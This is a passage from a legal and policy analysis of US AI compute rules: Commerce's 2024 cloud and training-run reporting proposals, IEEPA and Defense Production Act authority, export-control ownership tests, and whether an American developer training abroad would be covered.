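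The Iran sanctions apply directly to foreign subsidiaries. Until 2012 they covered the foreign branches of American companies but not all their subsidiaries, according to TURBOFAC's *OFAC IRAN IFSR 31 CFR 561.202*, a commentary on sanctions law. Congress then extended the sanctions to more subsidiaries. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), a foreign company that a US person owns or controls may not knowingly do business with Iran that would be illegal for its owner. If it does, the American owner faces the civil penalty.

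Under the Iran sanctions, owning or controlling a company can mean holding at least 50 percent of its equity, holding a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controlling its actions, policies or personnel decisions. This test is slightly wider than the one in Treasury's outbound investment rules. An American cloud company with exactly half of a Norwegian joint venture would meet the sanctions test, but under the outbound rules it would need more than half the votes or some other qualifying role.

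These sanctions are a limited precedent for the cloud rule, even though both rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556* describes the Iran program as the only one under that act that extends most of its prohibitions to all American-owned foreign companies. The program covers them because Congress passed a separate law. The Cuba sanctions also bind foreign subsidiaries, but under an older statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress gave Commerce no comparable instruction for cloud providers, so the outbound approach, which puts duties on the American parent, would have been the closer model.

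### Following the headquarters or the owner

Export rules on AI chips use a different test. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Norway therefore counts as Chinese, even if no individual owns 25 percent of the group.

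For a year, exporters had reason to doubt whether part of this requirement still applied. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026, confirmed that exporters still needed the licenses. The guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

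The move between regulations had also made the requirement stricter. The original version applied when an exporter knew who the chips were for. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* pointed out that under the later version an exporter could be liable without knowing that the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

The guidance applies to destinations outside the United States, so it doesn't affect the Delaware company's rental in Virginia. But if Commerce had used the same test for cloud customers, the provider would have had to treat that company as Chinese. Of these approaches, this test would most clearly improve the proposal, because it doesn't depend on finding an individual owner.

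The test would have the opposite effect on the American developer's Irish subsidiary. Its ultimate parent is in California, so it would count as American, and Commerce would lose the report that the current definition happens to produce. The Bureau of Industry and Security already treats American groups this way in one part of its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster explained that the exemption requires the company sending the chips to file reports.

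The cloud proposal has no such condition. It imposes duties on American providers but exempts American customers. A wider definition of "American" would therefore require more providers to check their customers while exempting more customers from the checks. Commerce could avoid this by defining "American" separately for providers and customers.

The 50 percent affiliates rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, extends Entity List restrictions to any company that listed companies own at least half of, directly or indirectly. The Entity List is the US list of foreign parties that need special export licenses. The rule adds listed companies' shares together, so it covers a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another. It also covers companies owned by certain unlisted parties that are themselves restricted because of who owns them. The cloud proposal's 25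 percent test has no provision for adding different people's shares together.

If the Chinese parent in the example were on the Entity List, its 90 percent stake would be well above the affiliates rule's threshold. But BIS described the companies at issue as "non-listed foreign affiliates", so Commerce would have had to adapt the rule before applying it to a Delaware company. If the parent were not on a restricted list and no restricted company owned half of it, the rule would change nothing.

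The rule is not in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025, and estimated that exporters would file 245 fewer license applications during the year. The rule was due to return in November 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027.

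## Why did the cloud rule look only at foreign customers?

Commerce wrote the proposal around foreign customers because Orders 13984 and 14110 both required it to. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security cited Order 13984's focus on foreign hackers as its reason for not making providers verify American customers. Both orders were also based on an emergency law for foreign threats. These reasons explain the identity checks well, but they explain less convincingly why the training-run reports left out American developers.

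### Hackers who disappear before the subpoena arrives

The identity checks were meant to give investigators records to follow after a foreign hacker had switched servers and destroyed the evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose a two-year retention period so that officials could still obtain those records, for example by subpoena, if they later suspected an account.

An American developer that rents a cluster in Norway doesn't pose this problem, because it has a registered name and an office in California where investigators can serve a subpoena.

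The training-run report, by contrast, was meant to tell Commerce about runs that nobody was investigating. A subpoena is a poor substitute because officials have to know about a run before they can demand its records. They could miss an American developer's run in Norway as easily as a French developer's run in Virginia.

Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks in Commerce's proposal but objected that the proposal did not fully explain what threat justified requiring reports on AI training. They pointed out that a hacker can use an existing open model instead of training a new one, and that cybercriminals had recently done so with Llama 2. Meta, an American company, trained Llama 2, so the developer's nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model.

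Some critics doubted that the foreign focus made sense even for stopping hackers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, cited a report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The committee had found no consistent way to tell foreign abusers of American servers from domestic ones quickly and accurately on a large scale. ITIF therefore wanted the government to address server abuse wherever the abuser was.

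### What the emergency law requires

Both orders drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). To use the act, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from outside the United States, and declare a national emergency over it. The president may then investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The person or the property must also be subject to US jurisdiction.

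The Act also lets the president require anyone to keep records and file reports about these transactions or about interests in foreign property. But the president can use the Act's powers only against the declared threat, so a new threat needs a new declaration.

A California developer that rents machines in Virginia from an American cloud company is hard to reach under this law. If Americans own both companies and the machines, no foreigner has an obvious interest in the rental. Commerce could require a report on a French customer because the customer's interest is foreign. The proposal treats beneficial owners by the same logic, since a French investor who owns a quarter of a California company might provide the foreign interest that the company lacks.

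Industry groups argued that even the proposed checks went too far. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include major American cloud providers, said that a provider could identify its foreign customers only by checking every customer, so the rule would regulate purely American transactions. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, made the same argument. Both relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about the settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis. The Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize the president to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran, because the lawsuits were not transactions in Iranian property.

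The objection would be strong against a report on an American customer's training run but weaker against a brief check of the customer's status. Commerce could defend the check as necessary to find the foreign transactions that the Act covers. No court has ruled on this, because Commerce never finalized the rule.

### Does an American's contract with a Norwegian provider qualify?

The Act applies more easily to an American developer's training run when the developer rents chips abroad than when it trains in Virginia, because the foreign interest is easier to find. The Norwegian company owns the chips, is a party to the contract and receives the payments. The developer is subject to US jurisdiction, so the president could in principle use the Act to make it report the rental.

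The outbound investment program is a precedent for using the Act this way. It began as an executive order under the Act, and American investors file the notices, so Treasury doesn't need power over the Chinese companies they invest in. But the president declared a separate emergency for that program, over countries of concern developing sensitive technologies.

The 2015 cyber emergency is a worse fit for the offshore training run. *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022), from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, describes the threat as malicious cyber activity carried out or directed by people located wholly or largely outside the United States. A California company training a model in Norway is not carrying out a cyberattack, and the people directing the work are in California.

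The government's best argument would be that foreign hackers might steal the model from the Norwegian data center and use it in attacks, so a report on the developer's security measures could help address a foreign cyber threat. This is plausible, but the same reasoning would let the government demand reports from any American company that keeps something useful to hackers on a foreign server, and a court might require a closer connection to a foreign threat.

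| Rental | Whom Commerce can compel | Foreign interest | Connection to the 2015 emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| French developer rents from an American cloud in Virginia | The cloud company | The developer's | Fairly direct, if the model could help foreign hackers |
| American developer with American owners rents from the same cloud | Both companies | Probably none | Indirect, through theft or misuse |
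| American developer rents from a Norwegian company in Norway | The developer | The Norwegian company's | Indirect, through theft or misuse |

A president could declare a new emergency, for example over foreign theft of American AI models, but the threat would still have to come mainly from abroad. If officials were worried about what an American developer's model might do without any foreign involvement, the Act would not apply.

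Even some supporters of wider reporting would have limited it to foreign customers. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) suggested relying on a different emergency, the one declared in Order 12938 over the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It proposed requiring reports on foreign customers' cloud purchases that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

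In June 2025 President Trump amended the 2015 cyber emergency order so that its sanctions apply only to "any foreign person", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Executive Order on Cyber Security* (2025). Defense One (2025) connected the change to claims by Trump and his allies that officials had turned cyber and surveillance powers against his circle. The amendment concerns sanctions and doesn't prohibit reporting duties for Americans, but it makes this administration less likely to impose such duties under the same emergency.

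### What the tariff ruling implies

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the power to "regulate" imports. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished that power from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

A duty to report a cloud rental is not a tax, so the U.S. Supreme Court's holding doesn't rule it out. The Court also described the Act's powers as tools for sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That helps the government, because an American developer that buys computing from a Norwegian company seems to fit the second category. But the Court was explaining why the listed powers do not include taxation, and it declined to define the full extent of the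 power to regulate imports.

Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that the president needs clear permission from Congress to claim powers of great economic and political importance, even in an emergency. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

That reasoning would be a greater obstacle to a broad licensing system for AI than to a reporting duty. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, while Commerce's highest estimate for the entire cloud rule was $171.7 million. The Act also explicitly mentions reports but not tariffs. A challenger would do better to argue that the reports had too little to do with the declared emergency.

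The Act also bars the president from regulating, directly or indirectly, the movement of "information or informational materials" across borders. CCIA argued that the cloud proposal would do this by covering services that carry content, such as content delivery networks. In 2020 a federal judge found that the government's restrictions on TikTok probably violated the same limit. A developer that trains in Norway sends data there and brings a finished model back, so a ban on renting computing power there would invite the same objection. The objection to a reporting duty would be weaker, because the data could still move freely.

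Legal commentators have doubted that the Act could support broader oversight of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the Act among the promising existing powers, behind the Defense Production Act and the export control rules, but concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. A Lawfare article on whether the president could require vetting of AI models concluded that the Act could be dismissed "fairly easily" as a legal basis. Vetting is a much larger demand than reporting where a model was trained, so that conclusion doesn't settle whether the Act could support a reporting requirement.

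### Whom Commerce could punish

Commerce can fine an American cloud company, and the Justice Department can prosecute its executives, but a Norwegian company with no American office, property or cloud account could ignore a letter from Commerce. Feldgoise and Dohmen also pointed out that the two orders gave Commerce authority only over American providers. Commerce might still influence a foreign company through the company's supply of American chips, but that would require export controls.

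A demand for customer records could also cause a dispute with the company's government. ITIF warned that France and other European countries already cited possible American access to data as a reason to restrict American cloud companies. Ordering a Norwegian company to send information about its customers to Washington would strengthen their complaint.

These difficulties explain why the proposal put duties only on American sellers, but not why it left out the developer in California, which Commerce could fine as easily as it could fine a cloud company in Virginia.

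American providers might also have been hard to supervise. The Center for AI Policy complained that Commerce planned to examine providers' written procedures but had few ways to check whether providers followed them. It wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of cases every year, showing how it had applied its procedures to real customers.

### What the checks would cost

The Commerce Department did not know how many companies the rule would affect beyond about 25 core providers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security reached a high estimate of 1,837 by adding all 1,812 American firms that the Census Bureau classified as telecommunications resellers, while acknowledging that most of them probably did not resell cloud services.

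Besides setting up and updating an identification program, each company with foreign resellers would spend about 184 hours teaching the resellers the rules and processing reports. The total annualized cost would be between $270,672 and $171.7 million. Commerce could not put a dollar value on the benefits.

Commerce assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that required checks, and that each check would take about 20 minutes, or up to about 333 hours a year. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called these numbers unrealistic. It cited a survey of banks in which a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500, compared with Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes and $39. It also reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

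The coalition opposed the rule, and bank reviews are a questionable comparison for a cloud account that someone opens to host a website. Its more convincing point was that providers would have to check American customers too, because, as ITIF explained, a foreign customer could otherwise avoid the rule by claiming to be American. Exempting Americans would therefore save providers less work than it appears.

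The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, worried that providers might ask customers for passports or green cards, since a driver's license doesn't show that someone is a US person. Providers might then keep copies in case of an audit. The group wanted Commerce to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after confirming a customer's status.

Cost is a good reason to spare millions of ordinary American customers a full identity check, but a weak reason to leave out American training runs, because few customers train very large models. Commerce estimated that a provider would need about 20 minutes on average to file a report on a training run. Even if it took 20 hours, the labor would cost a trivial amount compared with a large cluster.

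Privacy law was a more serious problem for the reports. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that providers would violate the Stored Communications Act by filing them, since the Act generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Requiring providers to report American customers would raise the same problem, but requiring developers to report their own training would not, because the Act restricts what providers disclose about their customers.

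### Would customers have moved abroad?

Groups that disagreed about much else warned that the rule would send business to foreign clouds. ITIF thought law-abiding foreign customers might switch to avoid the risk of having their activities reported. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected foreign providers to win customers through lower costs and less intrusive checks, especially businesses that would otherwise have to disclose their owners. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, warned of a loss of trust in American providers and suggested that Commerce consider the AI reports separately.

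Feldgoise and Dohmen had the same concern about the AI reports. They recommended that Commerce go ahead with identity checks but wait to require the reports until allied countries adopted similar rules. Otherwise, they argued, developers would have an incentive to rent from non-US providers, whatever their intentions.

None of these comments estimates how many customers would leave. Developers also choose a cluster for its price, its chips and how soon it will be available, so a short report might not change many decisions. Still, the reporting requirement would give foreign customers a reason to leave American clouds. If it also covered American developers, they would have a reason to rent in Norway, where the proposal required no report.

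### A defect or a division of labor?

The drafters may have made a mistake by adding AI reporting requirements to the rule about hackers without reconsidering whose training mattered. The comments from CCIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Feldgoise and Dohmen don't mention an American developer that rents computing power abroad, which suggests the case was easy to overlook.

Alternatively, the drafters may have expected a different rule to cover Americans. Order 14110 also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies for national defense, to make companies building especially large models disclose their training and safety tests. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies affected. The Act does not require a foreign interest in the transaction. American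 developers would therefore report their own training, while cloud companies would report the foreign developers that Commerce could not easily compel to report themselves.

This explanation of the drafters' intent is more convincing because both duties appear in the same section of the order. Under it, leaving Americans out of the cloud rule was reasonable, provided that the developers' own reports would have covered training abroad.

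## Would developers' own reports to Commerce have caught training abroad?

Developers' own reports would mostly have caught training abroad. In September 2024, Commerce proposed requiring American developers to report their largest training runs. The proposal did not limit this duty to machines in the United States, so a California developer training on the Norwegian company's chips would have had to report. But no other company would have confirmed the developer's account, and an American company could probably have avoided the rule by having a foreign subsidiary do the training.

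### A law for surveying industry

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly about supplies. It lets the president make companies put government orders first, and it provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production of critical goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Section 705 gives the president the less familiar power to collect information. The president may obtain it from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce holds this power under Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and its Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey industries that the military depends on. Most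 of these surveys cover employment, suppliers, finances and production.

Section 4.2(a) of Order 14110 told Commerce to use the Act to require reports from AI companies. Companies developing a dual-use foundation model, or intending to, would have to describe the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

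On January 26, 2024, three days before it published the cloud proposal, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The September 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have made the reports regular. It would also have required companies to come forward themselves, whereas the survey went only to companies that officials already knew about.

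### Which companies and which runs

The duty would have applied to every "covered U.S. person". Like "US person" in the cloud proposal, the term includes individual Americans, American companies and those companies' foreign branches.

The cloud proposal's definition covers any person located in the United States, which can include a foreign company. The September proposal's definition is the same except that it adds the word "individual" in parentheses, so it would not cover a British company that trained a model at its own American data center unless the company used an American subsidiary.

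Read literally, the definition might also have required an American engineer who ran a training job for a French laboratory to report the job personally. Commerce probably didn't intend this, since it expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and described them all as well-resourced technology companies.

A covered person would have had to notify Commerce about either of two activities. One was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single addition or multiplication, so multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two. Commerce wrote in 2024 that the threshold exceeded the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which Order 14110 had set a threshold of 10²³ operations.

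The order was about dual-use foundation models, but the proposed text covers "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a developer couldn't have avoided the first notice by arguing that its model was harmless. It might have had more success arguing that each stage of training was a separate run. The definition of training includes later stages such as fine-tuning, but Commerce did not specify whether to add the stages together. A developer that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 5 × 10²⁵ to refine it could have claimed that these were two runs, both too small to report.

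The other activity was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster. The cluster's machines had to be linked, directly or through one another, by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, and together have a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. That figure excludes gains from sparsity, a shortcut that lets some chips run faster by skipping zeros.

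### Does a run in Norway count?

The training-run threshold depends on the size of the run and who conducts it. The proposal defines "United States", but it uses the term to identify covered persons and never requires the chips to be there. Covered persons include companies' foreign branches, which suggests that Commerce did not intend to exclude activity abroad. The California developer is organized under US law, and it would be conducting the run even though someone else owned the machines.

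Commerce wanted to know which models American companies were producing, and an American company would own this model even if it was trained in Norway. Commerce could give that reason if a developer objected that the Act concerns American industry and so doesn't cover a Norwegian data center. Commerce would also be asking a company in California for information, which doesn't require Norway's cooperation.

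The answer could change if the developer hired the Norwegian company to do the training, because that company would then arguably be "conducting" the run. The cloud proposal addressed such arrangements by covering training "for or on behalf of" someone else, but the September proposal has no such phrase.

It is less clear whether renting a cluster means "coming into possession" of it, because Commerce defined neither "acquiring" nor "possession". In ordinary usage, a tenant possesses a rented house without owning it. By that reasoning, a developer with an exclusive five-year lease on an entire cluster would possess the cluster. But a cloud customer usually has only remote access, while the provider keeps the machines, controls the building and can cut off the service. Commerce's explanation refers to companies that "have the computing hardware necessary", which doesn't settle the matter.

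A long exclusive lease probably would have counted, but renting shared capacity by the hour probably wouldn't have. The offshore run was reportable either way because of its size. The distinction matters more for a developer that rents a large foreign cluster to serve users or run many small experiments, because that developer may never do a run above the threshold.

The reporting proposal would have covered some foreign clusters through their owners. If a New York investor bought a large enough cluster and placed it in the Norwegian company's data center, the investor would have had to report acquiring it. The cloud proposal would have required nothing in that case.

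Foreign subsidiaries are the clearest gap. An Irish subsidiary of a California developer is organized under Irish law, so it is not a covered US person, and the proposal does not extend coverage to foreign companies that a US company controls. If the subsidiary's own staff in Dublin conducted a training run, the proposal would not have required anyone to report it. If engineers in California started and supervised the run, Commerce could argue that the parent was conducting it, even if the subsidiary had signed the rental contract. The proposal also has no provision against moving a run to a subsidiary to avoid reporting.

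### Fifty thousand chips for sixty days

Suppose the developer rents 50,000 chips in Norway for 60 days. Each chip can perform at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. These speeds are assumptions chosen to keep the numbers simple.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster's maximum speed | 50,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
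| Speed in practice | 40% of the maximum | 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁹) | 2 million seconds, or about 23 days |
| Total after 60 days | 5 × 10¹⁹ × 5.184 million seconds | About 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations |

The run is more than twice the reporting threshold. If renting the cluster counts as possessing it, the cluster would also have to be reported, because the cutoff at these speeds is 40,000 chips and the cluster has more.

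A training run on a smaller cluster could still be reportable. With 20,000 of the same chips, the developer would be well below the cluster threshold but would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 58 days. With 2,304 chips, the number ByteDance reportedly rented from Nscale in Norway, reaching that total would take about 502 days. So the rule would have applied to a developer renting tens of thousands of chips for a few months, but not to most smaller rentals.

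Notices were due on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. Each had to include the activities planned for the following six months. If the developer decided on May 20 to begin the run on September 1, its first notice would be due on July 15. Commerce would then send questions, which the developer would have to answer within 30 calendar days. If the questions arrived on July 22, the answers would be due by August 21, eleven days before training started. The run would pass the threshold on September 24 and still be running when the next notice was due on October 15.

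This schedule works well for plans made months ahead but poorly for quick decisions. Suppose the developer found spare capacity in Norway, decided on July 20 to use it and started training on August 1. The July 15 deadline would already have passed, so its first notice would be due on October 15, which is 16 days after the 60-day run ended. Had the cloud proposal applied to the rental, its deadline of 15 days after a transaction would have produced an earlier report.

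### From an email to a full report

The developer would first have emailed a Commerce address to identify the planned or completed activity. It would then have answered questions from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau would have had to ask about the training, its physical and cyber protections, who owned and possessed the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. It could also have asked about other safety or national security matters. The developer would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days, with the option of asking for more, to respond to requests for clarification.

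The required topics don't include the location of the cluster or the name of the company that runs it. The Bureau would probably have found out anyway, because Order 14110 called for the locations of large clusters and the Bureau was free to ask. A developer would also have had trouble describing the physical security of a training run without mentioning that it was in someone else's data center in Norway. But the text guarantees only that Commerce would have learned about a run, not that it would have learned the run was abroad.

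After a reportable activity, the developer would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. A single training run in Norway would therefore have kept it in contact with Commerce for almost two years afterward.

The proposal sets no penalties of its own, but under Section 705, willfully failing to report is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would mean little to a company spending $144 million on the 60-day rental, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. Any deterrent would have come from the risk of prison and the damage to the company's relations with the government. The cloud proposal, by contrast, allowed civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction.

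### Relying on the developer's word

Under the September 2024 proposal, most of the evidence would have come from the developer, the company with the most to hide. This has some advantages, because the developer knows what it is planning, what the model can do and how it was tested, while a cloud provider may know only how many chips the customer used and for how long. No provider could have given Commerce red-team results or told it about a run that the customer hadn't yet arranged.

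But a provider's records would have made false or mistaken reports easier to spot. In the example, the Norwegian company would bill for 72 million chip-hours (50,000 chips for 1,440 hours). If the developer didn't report the run and later claimed that it had used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, that claim would mean the chips had run at about 14 percent of their maximum speed, compared with the 40 percent assumed here. Commerce would then have had a reason to ask about the run, though the low speed wouldn't prove the developer was lying, since it might have spent half the time on small experiments.

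For training inside the United States, the proposal included a limited check of this kind. The American owner of a large cluster would have had to report acquiring it, so Commerce would have known that the cluster existed even if a customer failed to report a run on it. The Norwegian owner would have had no such duty. The table shows which reports Commerce could have expected if both 2024 proposals had taken effect. It covers training runs above the threshold, on clusters also large enough to be reportable, by developers with only American owners.

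| Training run | Developer's report on the run | Report from the cluster's owner | Cloud provider's report on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer uses its own cluster in Texas | Yes | Yes, but the owner is the developer | None |
| American developer rents from an American cloud company that owns a cluster in Virginia | Yes | Yes | None |
| American developer rents from an American cloud company that owns a cluster in Norway | Yes | Yes | None |
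| American developer rents from a Norwegian company that owns a cluster in Norway | Yes | None | None |
| American developer's Irish subsidiary rents the same Norwegian cluster and trains there | Probably none | None | None |

A cluster owner would have reported only that it had the cluster, not what each customer did with it. In the second and third rows, Commerce would still have had a company to question. In the fourth row, Commerce would have depended entirely on the developer to learn about the run.

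Section 705 would have let Commerce check the developer's report by taking sworn testimony from the developer's executives and inspecting its books, including the contract and invoices from the Norwegian company. Those records would have been in California, so Commerce wouldn't have needed Norway's consent. But officials would first have needed a reason to look, and the proposal didn't provide for routine inspections.

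Some supporters of the proposal wanted other sources of information. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recommended a chip registry to track large collections of computing hardware, a confidential channel for workers at covered companies to report to the government, and fuller quarterly reports on safety tests. A registry would help with the offshore run only if it tracked chips after they left the country. The channel for workers would be useful wherever the training took place, because the developer's engineers would know about the run.

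### Objections to the reports

The main legal objection is that a law about military supplies is a poor basis for monitoring AI developers. The Act defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity", so presidents can apply it broadly. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy by expanding what counts as national defense. Grabow is criticizing subsidies, but his argument applies to reporting too.

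Commerce answered by tying each kind of question to the defense industry. Manufacturers already put AI into aircraft, satellites and security software, so the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models and whether those models would be available, reliable and hard to attack. That need is a good reason to ask an American company about a model it is training in Norway, where the weights might be harder to protect.

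Commerce's other reason, preparing for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons, has less to do with what American industry can produce. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said the information would be "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like safety regulation than an industry survey. But the law firm Steptoe pointed out that the proposal would only have let the Bureau collect data, not order safety measures. A court would probably have accepted a demand for information more readily than an order to change practices, and Section 705 explicitly mentions reports. Commerce's weaker point would have been the link between some of its questions and the defense industry.

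The reporting burden was a smaller problem. Commerce estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. If 15 companies split that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even if the estimate was several times too low, the cost would be small for a company that could afford such a training run. The deadlines might have been harder to meet, especially the seven days allowed for clarifying a technical answer.

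Trade secrets were a more serious concern. A competitor would want to know when a developer plans to start a large training run, and a foreign intelligence service would want to know where the weights will be. Commerce would have held this information for every leading American developer. It acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

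Section 705 prohibits publishing or disclosing the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. That protects companies against officials who might pass their plans to a rival, but not against hackers. Commerce could have reduced that risk by keeping the first notice brief and collecting the rest through a secure system instead of by email. The risk of hacking is a good reason to collect less information and store it carefully, but it doesn't justify exempting training runs abroad, where theft of the weights may be a greater concern.

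### What remains of the proposal

Commerce had not finalized the rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the proposal. The proposal stayed on the regulatory agenda that spring, but there is no sign that Commerce has issued a final rule since.

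Commerce kept its survey power after the revocation because that power comes from the Act and the older delegation in Order 13603. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on additive manufacturing, a form of industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. Commerce could in principle send AI developers another survey like the one from January 2024 and ask where they train their models. But a survey would cover only one point in time and wouldn't provide the regular notices of future plans.

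The Trump administration has used other parts of the Act for different purposes, including domestic minerals and energy, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2026, the president used it again to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). These uses show that the administration is willing to interpret national defense broadly, but they don't suggest that it wants reports from AI developers.

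The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) says a law passed in November extended it to January 30, 2026. Section 705 is not among the few sections the report lists as permanent. If the September 2024 proposal had been in force, the notice for October 15, 2025, would have been due during the lapse, when Commerce had no clear authority to demand it.

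Congress then extended the Act to September 30, 2026, through the annual defense bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law later moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The president signed that law on September 2, GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported.

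A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If Congress lets the Act expire on December 11, Commerce will lose the power to make AI developers answer even a one-time survey.

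## Which laws in force follow a developer that trains abroad?

California and the European Union already have laws that cover an American developer's largest models wherever the chips are, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. So the California developer that trains in Norway has legal duties, but most of them apply when it releases the model or starts using it. Only the EU law can make it notify a government before training ends, and that notice goes to the European Commission rather than the US Commerce Department.

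### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", a term that covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A frontier model is one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same number Commerce used in its September 2024 proposal.

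The definition doesn't mention where training takes place, so the developer falls under the law when it starts its run in Norway. The law counts the computing power a developer intends to use, so it applies even before the run passes the threshold. It also adds the stages of training together, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by calling them separate runs, as it might have under the September 2024 proposal.

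A California developer that trains in Norway would have a weak argument that SB 53 exceeds the state's authority, because the law regulates what the company publishes and what it tells California officials. A developer based elsewhere, with few Californian customers, would have a stronger argument.

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists the main duties: publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Starting a training run triggers none of these duties. The developer publishes its transparency report when it releases the model. The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions, not where the chips are. The safety framework describes the company's general procedures, so it could stay the same whether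 the next run was in Texas or Norway.

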